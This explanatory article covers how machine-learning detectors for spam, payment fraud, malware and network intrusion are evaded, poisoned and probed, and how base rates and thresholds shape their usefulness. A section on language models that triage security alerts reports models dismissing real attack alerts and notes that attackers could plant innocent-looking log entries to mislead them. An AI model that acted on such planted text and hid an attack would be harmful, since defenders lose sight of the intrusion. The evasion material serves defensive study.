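# Robustness of AI Systems Used Against Adaptive Opponents

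## What makes a task adversarial

Many organisations use machine learning to find things that other people want to keep hidden. Banks check card payments for fraud, antivirus companies scan files for malicious code, police forces compare faces in camera footage with photographs of suspects, and armed forces search aerial images for vehicles and weapons. The robustness of such a system is its ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in which its designers trained and tested it. Conditions can change by accident, as when fog blurs a camera image, but in these fields people also change them on purpose.

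A task is adversarial if someone gains when the system errs and can change their behaviour to make it err. Reading scans for tumours is ordinary prediction, however difficult, because nobody gains when a tumour is missed. A loan applicant with a bad repayment record gains from a mistaken approval but cannot change that record. The task becomes adversarial if the lender also relies on an income figure that the applicant supplies. An adaptive opponent observes how a system responds and changes tactics accordingly. Some people who want a system to fail never adapt, because they see too little of its behaviour to learn from it.

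### Why accuracy on past data does not last

Designers usually estimate a system's accuracy by training it on some past cases and testing it on others. The estimate holds for future cases only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case appears about as often and looks much the same as before. Statisticians call cases that meet this condition and are also independent of one another "independent and identically distributed". Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that an adversary who modifies the data for profit breaks this assumption. Such changes also reduce accuracy more than random noise of the same size, because the opponent shifts cases towards those the system gets wrong.

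Data also change without opponents. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a detector's inputs and what is harmful. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes a burst of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon faded, and most of the words peculiar to it stopped being useful signs of spam. The sellers were following the news, and retraining a filter on recent mail could keep it up to date with such changes.

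Fawcett treated the contest between spammers and filters as a separate cause of drift. Early spam had predictable subject lines, which simple filters caught. When filters began to scan message bodies for words such as "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or broke up words with formatting code that readers never saw. Some filters then stripped out the odd punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with common English words to confuse filters that used word statistics.

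In an adversarial task, the data change in response to the classifier. The more weight a filter gives a feature, the more reason the opponent has to alter it, so deploying the filter weakens the pattern its designers found in the old data. Methods for handling ordinary drift do not solve this problem. As Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), such methods allow the data to change over time but do not allow that change to depend on the classifier.

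Researchers worked this out largely on spam. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that most people in the field had at first trusted learning filters to defeat spam. But in January 2003 Graham-Cumming (2003), in *The Spammer's Compendium*, reported that spammers seemed to have noticed programs like his own filter, POPFile, and had started to respond. According to a BBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he later sent himself one message 10,000 times with different random words added, then used the copies that got through to train a second filter to pick the words most useful for getting past the first. Research on such attacks was still thin, and Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, found that developers had mostly reacted to each new trick as it appeared. Dalvi and colleagues then included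 the spammer in the learning problem as a player whose best reply the designer works out in advance. A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that this player knows the filter perfectly and asked how much he could learn about it by experiment. The idea is older, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early work on evasion to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li.

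### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

A detector is a system that scores an event, file, person or object and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest kind, which Lowd and Meek analysed, describes each case by n features, x₁ to xₙ, gives each feature a weight, and flags the case if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

where T is the threshold. In a spam filter, x₁ might equal 1 if the message contains the word "refinance" and 0 if it does not. Words typical of spam have positive weights and words typical of honest mail have negative ones. The difference between a message's score and T is the amount that a spammer has to take off to get it delivered. Neural networks compute the score in a far more complicated way, but a detector built on one still compares the result with a threshold.

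The detector is correct when it flags a harmful case or passes a harmless one. Flagging a harmless case is a false positive, or false alarm, and passing a harmful one is a false negative, or miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

One of the experiments by Dalvi and colleagues shows how the usual measures work. They took 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, was therefore about 17%. A standard filter missed 94 spam messages and flagged 2 honest ones. Four figures follow from these counts:

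- The detection rate, the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, was 387 out of 481, or 80%.
- The false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, was 2 out of 2,412, or less than 0.1%.
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful, was 387 out of 389, or 99.5%.
- Accuracy, the share of all cases that it classified correctly, was 97%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and payment fraud, for one, is far rarer than one case in six.

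The researchers then simulated a spammer who knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each message. All 481 spam messages got through. False alarms stayed at 2, because a spammer has no control over other people's mail. Accuracy fell only to 83% even though the filter caught no spam, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy as a measure of a detector. Assuming complete knowledge is generous to the spammer. In a milder test, Rios Insua and colleagues added one word typical of legitimate mail to each spam message, and the share of spam their filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, with wide variation between repeated trials.

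### Evasion, poisoning and probing

Adding those words was evasion, which means changing an input so that a deployed detector misclassifies it. Evasion doesn't require calculation. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or presented deepfakes or pictures of other people, to claim unemployment benefits. But the disguised input must still serve the opponent's purpose, and a spammer who removes every suspicious word from an advertisement may find that it no longer sells the product.

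Poisoning attacks the detector earlier, by corrupting the data it learns from. *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008), a message to the mailing list of the SpamBayes filter, relayed a research result that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make that filter useless. The attacker sends spam containing a huge list of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. Mason doubted that this mattered much in practice, because he had not seen spammers use a very similar attack that researchers had described in 2004.

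An opponent can want a detector to raise false alarms as much as to miss real threats. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an attacker who makes a security camera treat stray cats as intruders until the operator stops trusting it and switches it off. An opponent may also want a false alarm to be believed. In 1944 the Allies placed inflatable tanks in England opposite Calais, and German analysts studying aerial photographs mistook them for an invasion force.

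Probing means submitting inputs to learn from the system's responses. Graham-Cumming's 10,000 messages were probes. A probe may do no damage itself, but the opponent learns from it what kind of evasion is likely to work.

### What the opponent knows

NIST sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing in advance and may only be able to submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know which features a detector uses but not their weights.

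An opponent who can only probe the system learns much more from a score than from a decision. With a score, the opponent can see that a change has helped even when the detector still flags the input, and can continue in the same direction. If the system returns only a decision, most small changes have no visible effect, and the opponent learns something only when an input crosses the threshold.

Rios Insua and colleagues think that attackers almost never have complete knowledge of the system they attack, except perhaps when they are insiders. Designers still have reason to assume complete knowledge in tests, because it gives a worst case. An adaptive attack is a test attack designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. The system's owner may employ a group, called a red team, to carry it out.

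According to Lowd and Meek, real opponents combine prior knowledge with observation and experiment. Wittel and Wu showed that a little prior knowledge can be enough to get spam past a filter. They took one short spam message that two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both recognised, and made 1,000 versions of it, each with 100 random dictionary words added. SpamBayes accepted none as honest mail, although it marked 978 as "unsure". When they drew the words from a list of common English words instead, SpamBayes accepted 943. This attack required no knowledge of the filter's weights, only a guess that everyday words occur in everyday mail. CRM114, however, caught every version in both tests. The experiment used a single original message, so it cannot rank the two filters in general, but it suggests that a disguise that works on one detector may fail on another. This gives some protection to people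 whose opponents cannot tell which detector they use. The protection is weaker where a whole organisation shares one filter, because a spammer can get an account there and test messages in private.

### A payment filter and its next version

Rios Insua and colleagues introduce the problem with fraud. Criminals find that a very large transaction attracts attention, so they make several small ones instead. Suppose a bank finds that most of the money stolen from its customers' accounts left in large transfers, and decides to hold every transfer above €5,000. This rule would have caught 80% of the fraudulent transfers in last year's records.

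A fraudster has the passwords to several accounts with about €9,000 in each. He tries to empty the first in one transfer, and the bank holds it. From the second account he sends €4,000, which goes through, and then the remaining €5,000 in two equal parts. He sees only the bank's decisions and never learns the threshold, but he does not need to know it. The bank's figure of 80% was accurate for last year, when no fraudster had a reason to split a transfer.

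The bank's next rule catches the split payments by adding up all transfers that leave an account within 24 hours and comparing the total with €5,000. The fraudster can respond by spreading the transfers over several days, but each day gives the real owner another chance to notice the loss and call the bank. Lowd and Meek describe the same trade-off in credit-card fraud, where a thief who avoids certain purchases is less likely to be caught but also gains less. Dalvi and colleagues assume, reasonably, that an opponent stops disguising a case when the disguise would lose him more than he would gain by succeeding. The second rule can therefore be worth having even though a patient fraudster can get round it, if it reduces what he takes from each account.

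The fraudster's adaptation also makes some honest customers look more suspicious. Under the new rule, a customer who pays a rental deposit, the first month's rent and a removal firm on the same day may have her money held, which would not have happened under the first rule.

In this example, the bank committed to a rule, and the fraudster saw how the rule worked and responded. Game theorists call an interaction with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. Instead of waiting for the next trick, the bank could check some small transfers at random with fixed probabilities, which is a mixed strategy. It could also invent its own split transfers and train a model on them. This is a form of adversarial training, the practice of training a model on inputs altered to fool it.

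### Four fields compared

Dalvi and colleagues listed fraud, computer intrusion, counter-terrorism and aerial surveillance among the fields with arms races like the one over spam. The contest differs between fields, mainly because opponents do not all see the same things. The speeds in the table below are rough judgements based on how soon an opponent learns the result of an attempt, not measurements.

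| | Payment fraud | Malware | Policing | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | Thieves with stolen cards or account details | Authors of malicious software | People avoiding identification or using a false identity | An enemy armed force |
| **Opponent's gain** | Money | Access to computers and data, or a ransom | Freedom from arrest, or money from false claims | Survival of its forces, or enemy weapons wasted on decoys |
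| **Feedback the opponent sees** | Approval or refusal of each payment | Results from scanners run in private before release | Often nothing until an arrest or an inquiry | Which positions come under attack |
| **Speed of adaptation** | Hours to days | Hours to days | Months to years | Days to months in wartime |
| **Who suffers from a miss** | The account holder, or the bank or shop that bears the loss | The owner of the infected computer | Victims of further crimes, or taxpayers | Troops and civilians whom the undetected force attacks |
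| **Who suffers from a false alarm** | The customer whose payment fails, and the seller | Users and developers of a harmless program | The innocent person whom police stop, arrest or investigate | Civilians or friendly troops in a mistaken strike |

Malware authors are in the best position to learn what evades detection, since they can run a scanner on their own machines as often as they like without alerting anyone. A card thief learns within seconds whether a charge was accepted, but each refusal may make a stolen card unusable. Someone who walks past a police camera usually never learns whether it recognized them, and this slows adaptation more than any quality of the recognition software does.

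The errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. A bank can release a blocked payment and refund a stolen one, though not always quickly. Compensation does not undo a wrongful arrest, and a strike on the wrong vehicle is irreversible. Most people harmed by wrongful arrests or mistaken strikes are not opponents of the system. They do not know that a detector has scored them, and they have no reason to change their appearance or behavior to lower the score.

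## Rare targets, unequal costs and the choice of threshold

Harmful cases were common in the spam test by Dalvi and colleagues. They are much rarer in areas such as payment fraud and computer intrusion, where most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it makes few mistakes.

### Precision and the base rate

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Out of N cases, bN are harmful, and the detector flags a share d of them, which gives bdN correct alarms. The other (1 − b)N cases are harmless, and the detector flags a share f of them, which gives (1 − b)fN false alarms. Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

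precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given an intrusion into the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. The filter in that test had a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.08%. At those same rates, its precision would have been about 9% instead of 99.5% if only one message in 10,000 had been spam.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such probabilities, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what it means for computer security. He imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records come from intrusions and the base rate is 0.00002. The formula then gives these results:

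| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00001 | just over 66% |
| 70% | 0.00001 | 58% |
| 100% | 0.001 | about 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions lowers precision by only about eight percentage points, but raising the false alarm rate to one in a thousand makes nearly every alarm false. At that rate, if the detector groups records into events of ten, the security officer sees about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

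He acknowledged that his figure of two intrusions a day was a guess. He also had to guess how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Nobody had yet tested this, so he drew on studies of control rooms in power stations and factories and assumed that staff would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

### ROC curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the point where both rates are 0, because the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, to the point where both are 1, because the threshold is so low that the detector flags everything. Flagging cases at random gives the straight line between these two points, so a useful detector's curve must lie above that line.

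A single accuracy figure does not show this trade-off. In Axelsson's network, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.998% accurate. A detector that catches every intrusion with a false alarm rate of 0.001 is 99.9% accurate, so by this measure it is worse than no detector. Accuracy counts every error equally, and harmless cases are so numerous that it depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

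Researchers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a random one. This figure can mislead too, because it covers the whole curve, while an organisation looking for rare cases can use only the part with very few false alarms. Canale (2026) gives an extreme example in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. He tested MalConv, a neural network that looks for malware in the raw bytes of a file, on harmless programs built with software tools that were absent from its training data. The area under the curve was still 0.958, but the network caught no malware at any threshold he tested with a false alarm rate of 1% or less.

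Canale prefers to measure the share of attacks a detector finds within a fixed number of false alarms a day. In his simulation of a large company's network, simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1% of the attacks.

An adaptive opponent changes the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate by disguising cases so that they get lower scores. The detection rate then drops at each threshold while the false alarm rate stays the same, as happened when Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who knew their filter. Lowering the threshold can recover some of the lost detections, but it produces more false alarms than the designers expected from the old curve.

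### What each mistake costs

A ROC curve shows which pairs of true positive and false positive rates a detector can achieve. The best choice among them depends on the cost of each kind of error. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general rule of making the decision with the lowest expected cost in each case.

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of passing is p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper if (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

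p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold should be 50%. Many programs use this value by default, but *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that it is probably not the best choice.

Suppose a bank spends £5 of staff time on each payment it reviews, and a review always reveals whether the payment is fraudulent. Fraudulent payments are typically £500. A false alarm wastes £5. A miss costs £495, because the bank loses £500 but saves the cost of the review. The bank should therefore review any payment whose probability of fraud is above a threshold of 5 / (5 + 495), or 1%, which includes a payment that is 98% likely to be honest.

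The fraudster now switches to payments of £100. Each miss costs the bank £95, and the threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. A payment with a 3% probability of fraud is no longer worth reviewing. The best threshold therefore depends on how the opponent responds to it, and a bank that raises its threshold to 5% makes small thefts safer for the fraudster. Under this rule, the bank would never review a payment of £5 or less, whatever its score.

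This calculation treats every payment separately, but a bank that confirms one fraudulent payment can block the card and stop the rest. If the fraudster plans five payments of £100, catching the first saves the full £500, and the right threshold for that payment is 1% again. The threshold rises to 1.25% for the second payment, because £400 is still at stake, and reaches 5% only for the last. The bank does not know how many payments are still to come, so it has to estimate the number from earlier frauds.

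The example also leaves out the honest customer whose payment the bank delays. If the bank values her trouble at £20, a false alarm costs £25 and the threshold for a £500 payment rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Harm to innocent people is much harder to price when the false alarm leads to an accusation or an arrest.

A bank can use a different threshold for each payment. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2020) derives one for each transfer from the costs of misclassifying it. But as *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) points out, the basic rule sets thresholds from costs alone, regardless of how many cases they flag. If 1,000 payments a day exceed their thresholds and staff can review only 200, the rule doesn't determine which 200 to review. The bank then has to raise the thresholds or rank the payments and work down the list.

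The rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a detector trained on old cases will underestimate it for a fraud disguised in a new way. Even without disguise, a threshold can go wrong while other measures of performance stay good. Canale followed a malware detector for eleven months after its training and found that the area under its ROC curve never fell below 0.9986. He had set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but in two of those months the actual rate was 0.35% and 0.62%.

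### How analysts cope with false alarms

Large organisations usually send security alarms to a security operations centre, a team of analysts who decide which ones need investigation. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect this work. The 52 volunteers came from computing courses and the IT security office at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. Each played a junior analyst and judged 50 simulated alarms about "impossible travel", in which the same user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. For one group, 25 of the alarms were real. For the other group only seven were real, so 86% were false. (The experiment calls this share the "false alarm rate", but it is a share of alarms and not of harmless cases.)

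The median participant in each group recognised roughly 85% of the real alarms, and the experiment found no significant difference in detection. Participants who saw mostly false alarms took about 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4, and their precision was far lower, at 33% against 80%.

By Bayes' theorem, most of this drop in precision would occur even if false alarms had not damaged people's judgement, because fewer of the alarms were real. According to the published averages, participants who saw equal numbers of real and false alarms escalated 78% of the real ones and about 28% of the false ones. Someone who applied the same rates to seven real and 43 false alarms would escalate five or six real ones and twelve false ones, a precision of about 31%. Both groups judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly. The extra time is therefore better evidence than the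 drop in precision that false alarms burden analysts.

The experiment lasted an hour, and many of its participants were students, so it could not measure the effect of months of false alarms on professionals. An earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more threats when 99% of the messages were harmless. Real security teams often work under conditions closer to those of the earlier experiment.

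In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. They then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, one of whom said that 99% of the alarms his team generated were false positives. Some analysts objected to the term, however, and reserved "false alarm" for cases where a tool reports something that did not happen. Most of the unwanted alarms were what one analyst called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects what it was set to detect but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine whose owner has decided to keep it.

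Benign triggers count as false positives if the term means harmless cases that the detector flags. They take up as much of an analyst's time as any other false alarm. But they need a different fix, since a more accurate detector of old Java versions would produce just as many alarms. The tool needs information about which machines the organisation has chosen not to update. One interviewee had a customer that sold drop-leaf tables, or something like them, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The team could not turn the rule off, since a real attack might contain the same words.

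Analysts also have reasons to report alarms they doubt. Some interviewees worked for companies that monitor other firms' networks, and they described colleagues who reported almost everything to the customer for fear of missing something. The analyst bears the consequences of a miss, while the customer has to deal with most of the false alarms.

The precision of security alerts can depend heavily on whether failed attacks count as harmful. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The center's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and only 0.01% were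 connected with a successful attack. Their precision is therefore at least 27% if failed attacks count as harmful, and 0.01% if they don't.

Even this many network alerts could not have revealed four of the eleven attacks that succeeded during the period. The centre runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, so a company's figures may differ.

### Alarm overload as a tactic

An opponent can exploit analysts' limited time by deliberately causing false alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one.

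An attacker on a computer network first needs to know what sets off the detector. Many detection rules are public or easy to guess, and *RADAMS* (2021) notes that researchers have built tools that generate false positives by imitating the patterns in such rules. The attacker sends harmless traffic containing these patterns, waits for the alarms to pile up and then starts the real attack. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, call the decoys feints and model how they use up the attention of the people on duty. Their model shows how such an attack would work, but it doesn't measure how often attackers try it.

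Suppose a team can review 100 alarms a day and receives 100, two of which are real. If an attacker sets off another 900 and the team cannot tell which alarms are real, each real alarm has a 10% chance of being reviewed that day. The detector's detection rate has not changed, and the attacker did not have to disguise anything. Raising the threshold may not help, since decoys that match a rule exactly can score higher than the real attack.

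Flooding has drawbacks for the attacker. A sudden rise in alarms shows that something is wrong, and analysts can group similar alarms and dismiss them together. Huang and Zhu propose software that highlights selected alerts at intervals and keeps the others from distracting the operator. This protects the operator's attention, but the defence then depends on which alerts the software highlights.

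Teams sometimes ignore a real alarm even when there is no flood of decoys. In 2013, attackers stole card details from customers of the US retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a detector that Target had installed months earlier found the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Many security centres switch off such features because they don't trust their tools enough to let them interrupt normal business.

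### Language models that sort alerts

Language models can read an alert, search the logs for related events and recommend whether to dismiss it. So far, analysts seem to use them mainly as assistants. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who together sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They mostly wanted help with commands and writing, and seldom left important decisions to it.

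Some tests suggest that newer models could do more. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one test and 34 of 35 in another, with no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts. But a model with a true false alarm rate of 3.7% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 80 harmless alerts. If one alert in 10,000 came from a real attack, as in Illinois, that model would have a precision of about 0.25%. Half of the alerts in the larger test came from real attacks, which makes the task look much easier than it is.

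In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, 225 of them related to attacks. They used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with five common methods, such as letting it search repeatedly or check its own answer. With every method, the model missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The main problem was that it treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one method, it dismissed 30% of attack alerts when its searches found some records and 99% when they found none. Asking it to check its answers made the results worse, and one form of checking corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

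The researchers then built a system that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One copy of the model investigates and proposes an answer, a second challenges it, and a third decides. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. In a smaller comparison, the first copy alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the computation. Adding the other two copies cut false alarms from five to one, but it does not seem to explain the fall in misses.

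The full system's false alarm rate in the main test was about 1.2%. At a centre with 24,000 alerts a day, that rate would leave about 280 harmless alerts for people to investigate. The model would cost about $2,600 a day at the reported price of 11 cents an alert. Almost all the attack alerts in the test came from scans of websites, so the test gives little evidence of how well the system recognises later stages of an intrusion.

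In Canale's simulated network, language models removed about 90% of the false alarms that reached them. They also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, so no analyst would have seen those attacks. An attacker who planted plausible innocent explanations in the logs could hide more attacks.

Canale also trained a small model by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good decisions and penalises bad ones. The rewards implied a threshold that was easy to overlook. For a harmless alert, the model gained 1 point if it dismissed the alert and nothing if it sent it to an analyst. For a real attack, it lost 1 point if it dismissed the alert and gained half a point if it sent it on. A false alarm therefore scored 1 point less than the correct decision and a miss scored 1.5 points less, which puts the threshold at 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. A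 model trained this way does best by dismissing any alert with a lower chance than that of being an attack. Before this training, the model wrongly dismissed 36% of alerts for attack types it had never seen, and afterwards it dismissed between 43% and 86% in six training runs. Canale considers the rewards a likely cause but could not test this directly.

In his preferred design, a fixed rule sends the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model can dismiss other alerts only when its reported confidence is high. About 80% of the detected attacks then reached analysts regardless of the model's output. In three simulated networks, the model dismissed none of the 25 remaining attacks, but in three new networks it dismissed four.

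## How opponents learn what a detector misses

To evade a detector, an opponent has to find cases that serve his purpose and still score below the threshold. The fraudster in the earlier example needed only three transfers, because the bank's rule looked at a single amount. Real fraud detectors combine dozens of features, and the bank calculates many of them from records that a thief cannot see. He can search for gaps in several ways:

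| Route | How it works | What the opponent needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probing** | Submit test cases and compare those that pass with those that fail | An account or cards to test with | Many attempts, some of which may cost him a card |
| **Imitation** | Copy the habits of genuine customers | Records of genuine payments | Getting the records, and stealing less |
| **Substitute model** | Train a private detector and try out frauds on it | A large set of past payments | Getting data that banks guard closely |
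| **Trial and error** | Let a program adjust each fraud according to the results of earlier ones | A supply of cards and quick results | Failed frauds while the program learns |

### Probing the live system

Suppose a card issuer refuses every payment above a fixed limit, and a thief knows only that the limit is somewhere between zero and €10,000. He tries €5,000. If the payment passes, the limit is in the upper half of the range, and if it fails, in the lower half. Each further payment halves the range again, so after ten payments he knows the limit to within €10. On average about five of the ten will fail, and if each failure blocks a card, he loses five cards. If he instead started low and went up by €100 at a time, he would lose only one card, but it could take a hundred payments.

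Lowd and Meek showed that a similar search works against a linear detector, the kind that adds up weighted features. Their attacker can submit any case he likes but sees only the decision. He starts with one case that the detector flags and one that it passes. If the features are quantities such as amounts, he proceeds as follows:

1. He changes the features of the flagged case one at a time to match the other case. At some point the decision flips, so the feature he has just changed must affect the score.
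2. He finds the value of that feature at which the decision flips, then moves a fixed distance away from it. He now has a case whose distance from the threshold he knows.
3. He changes each of the other features in turn and finds, by repeated halving, how far he must move it to flip the decision. The larger a feature's weight, the smaller the change it needs, so these distances reveal the relative weights.
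4. He alters only the feature that lowers the score most for what the change costs him.

The number of queries is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of halvings per feature. A detector with 30 features might take a few hundred queries.

The search is harder if each feature is either present or absent, like a word in an email, because the attacker cannot change it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time. But the attacker doesn't need to know all the weights. He can start from a message that passes and bring it closer to the advertisement he wants to send by removing one difference at a time or replacing two differences with one, keeping each step that still gets through. If all differences are equally bad for him,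 the result has at most twice as many as the best possible disguise.

They tried this method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker could use. More than half the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. Against one filter, cutting the list from 23,000 words to the 1,000 most common reduced the median from 261,000 queries to 25,000, but the typical disguise then changed 34 words instead of 23. The attack failed in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other because the attacker never found a word that flipped the decision.

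*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to detectors whose flagged cases or passed cases form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. One example is a detector that passes every payment within a certain distance of a customer's average. The paper's attacker also finds a nearly optimal disguise without locating the whole boundary.

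A spammer with a test account can make thousands of queries, but a card thief can make far fewer. The thief also cannot change one feature while holding all the others fixed, because each card comes with a different history and each payment adds to it.

### Imitating genuine customers

A detector has to pass most genuine customers' payments, so a thief can copy those customers' behaviour instead of probing the detector. Researchers have studied this tactic most closely on BankSealer, a system that ranks online banking payments by risk so that analysts can check the riskiest. Carminati, Caron and colleagues reported in *Banksealer* (2015) that a leading Italian bank had deployed a version of the system.

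BankSealer measures how unusual a payment is for the customer and multiplies the result by the amount. It also sets limits on each customer's total spending and on the number of payments per day and per month. Each limit is the customer's average plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure normally varies.

In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) designed an attack by someone who knows all of this. The attacker infects a customer's computer with malware that collects her past payments, then uses them to reconstruct her profile. The money has to go to an account he can use, so he can choose only the amount and time of each payment. A program then looks for the payments that steal the most money while keeping each payment's risk score low and the totals below the limits.

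For customers with enough past payments to give a reliable profile, analysts who checked the riskiest 1% of payments would have found 81% of a mixed set of simulated frauds when the thief did not imitate his victims. When he did imitate them and made about 100 payments, the same amount of checking found only about 20%, though all of his payments were still among the riskiest 5%. When the test also included customers with fewer past payments, analysts had to check the riskiest 11% to find every fraud. The bank's staff could check between 1% and 5% of payments, so imitation could push some frauds past the payments they checked.

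The thief also had to limit himself to those 100 payments, only 1% of the frauds his program had generated, which cut his takings by a factor of about a hundred. The attack required a full history for each victim and a good estimate of the bank's settings. In 2018 the researchers knew of no banking malware that could do all this.

### Testing frauds on a substitute

A thief who has a large set of past payments can train his own detector and try out frauds on it in private. This works to the extent that detectors trained on similar data make similar mistakes. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on two sets of genuine payments from one banking group, with simulated frauds added. The attacker trained his detector on data from 2012 and 2013, and the bank's detectors used data from 2014 and 2015. He also had a month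 of each victim's payments, which averaged about 18 payments per victim. He discarded any planned fraud that his detector flagged and submitted the rest.

The test covered six detectors and three theft plans, which ranged from twenty payments of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. The table compares the disguised frauds with ordinary simulated ones, with ranges covering the three plans.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Disguised frauds missed |
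|---|---|---|
| **Random forest** | 4% | 60–63% |
| **XGBoost** | 6% | 80–87% |
| **Active learning** | 10% | 54–84% |
| **Neural network** | 13% | 85–89% |
| **Logistic regression** | 54% | 98–100% |
| **BankSealer** | 89% | 75–95% |

The figures for BankSealer are little help in judging the attack, since BankSealer missed most ordinary frauds as well. The researchers had kept the bank's settings for it and could not tune it like the other detectors. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had the best record against ordinary frauds and resisted all three plans fairly well.

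Even so, most of the disguised payments got past the random forest. But it flagged at least one payment in 93% of the attacks that used twenty small payments and in 68% of those that used five large ones, because each extra payment gave it another chance to detect the theft.

The biggest obstacle to this attack is getting the data. An old dataset from the same bank was good enough in the experiment, which did not include one from a different bank.

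### Learning by trial and error

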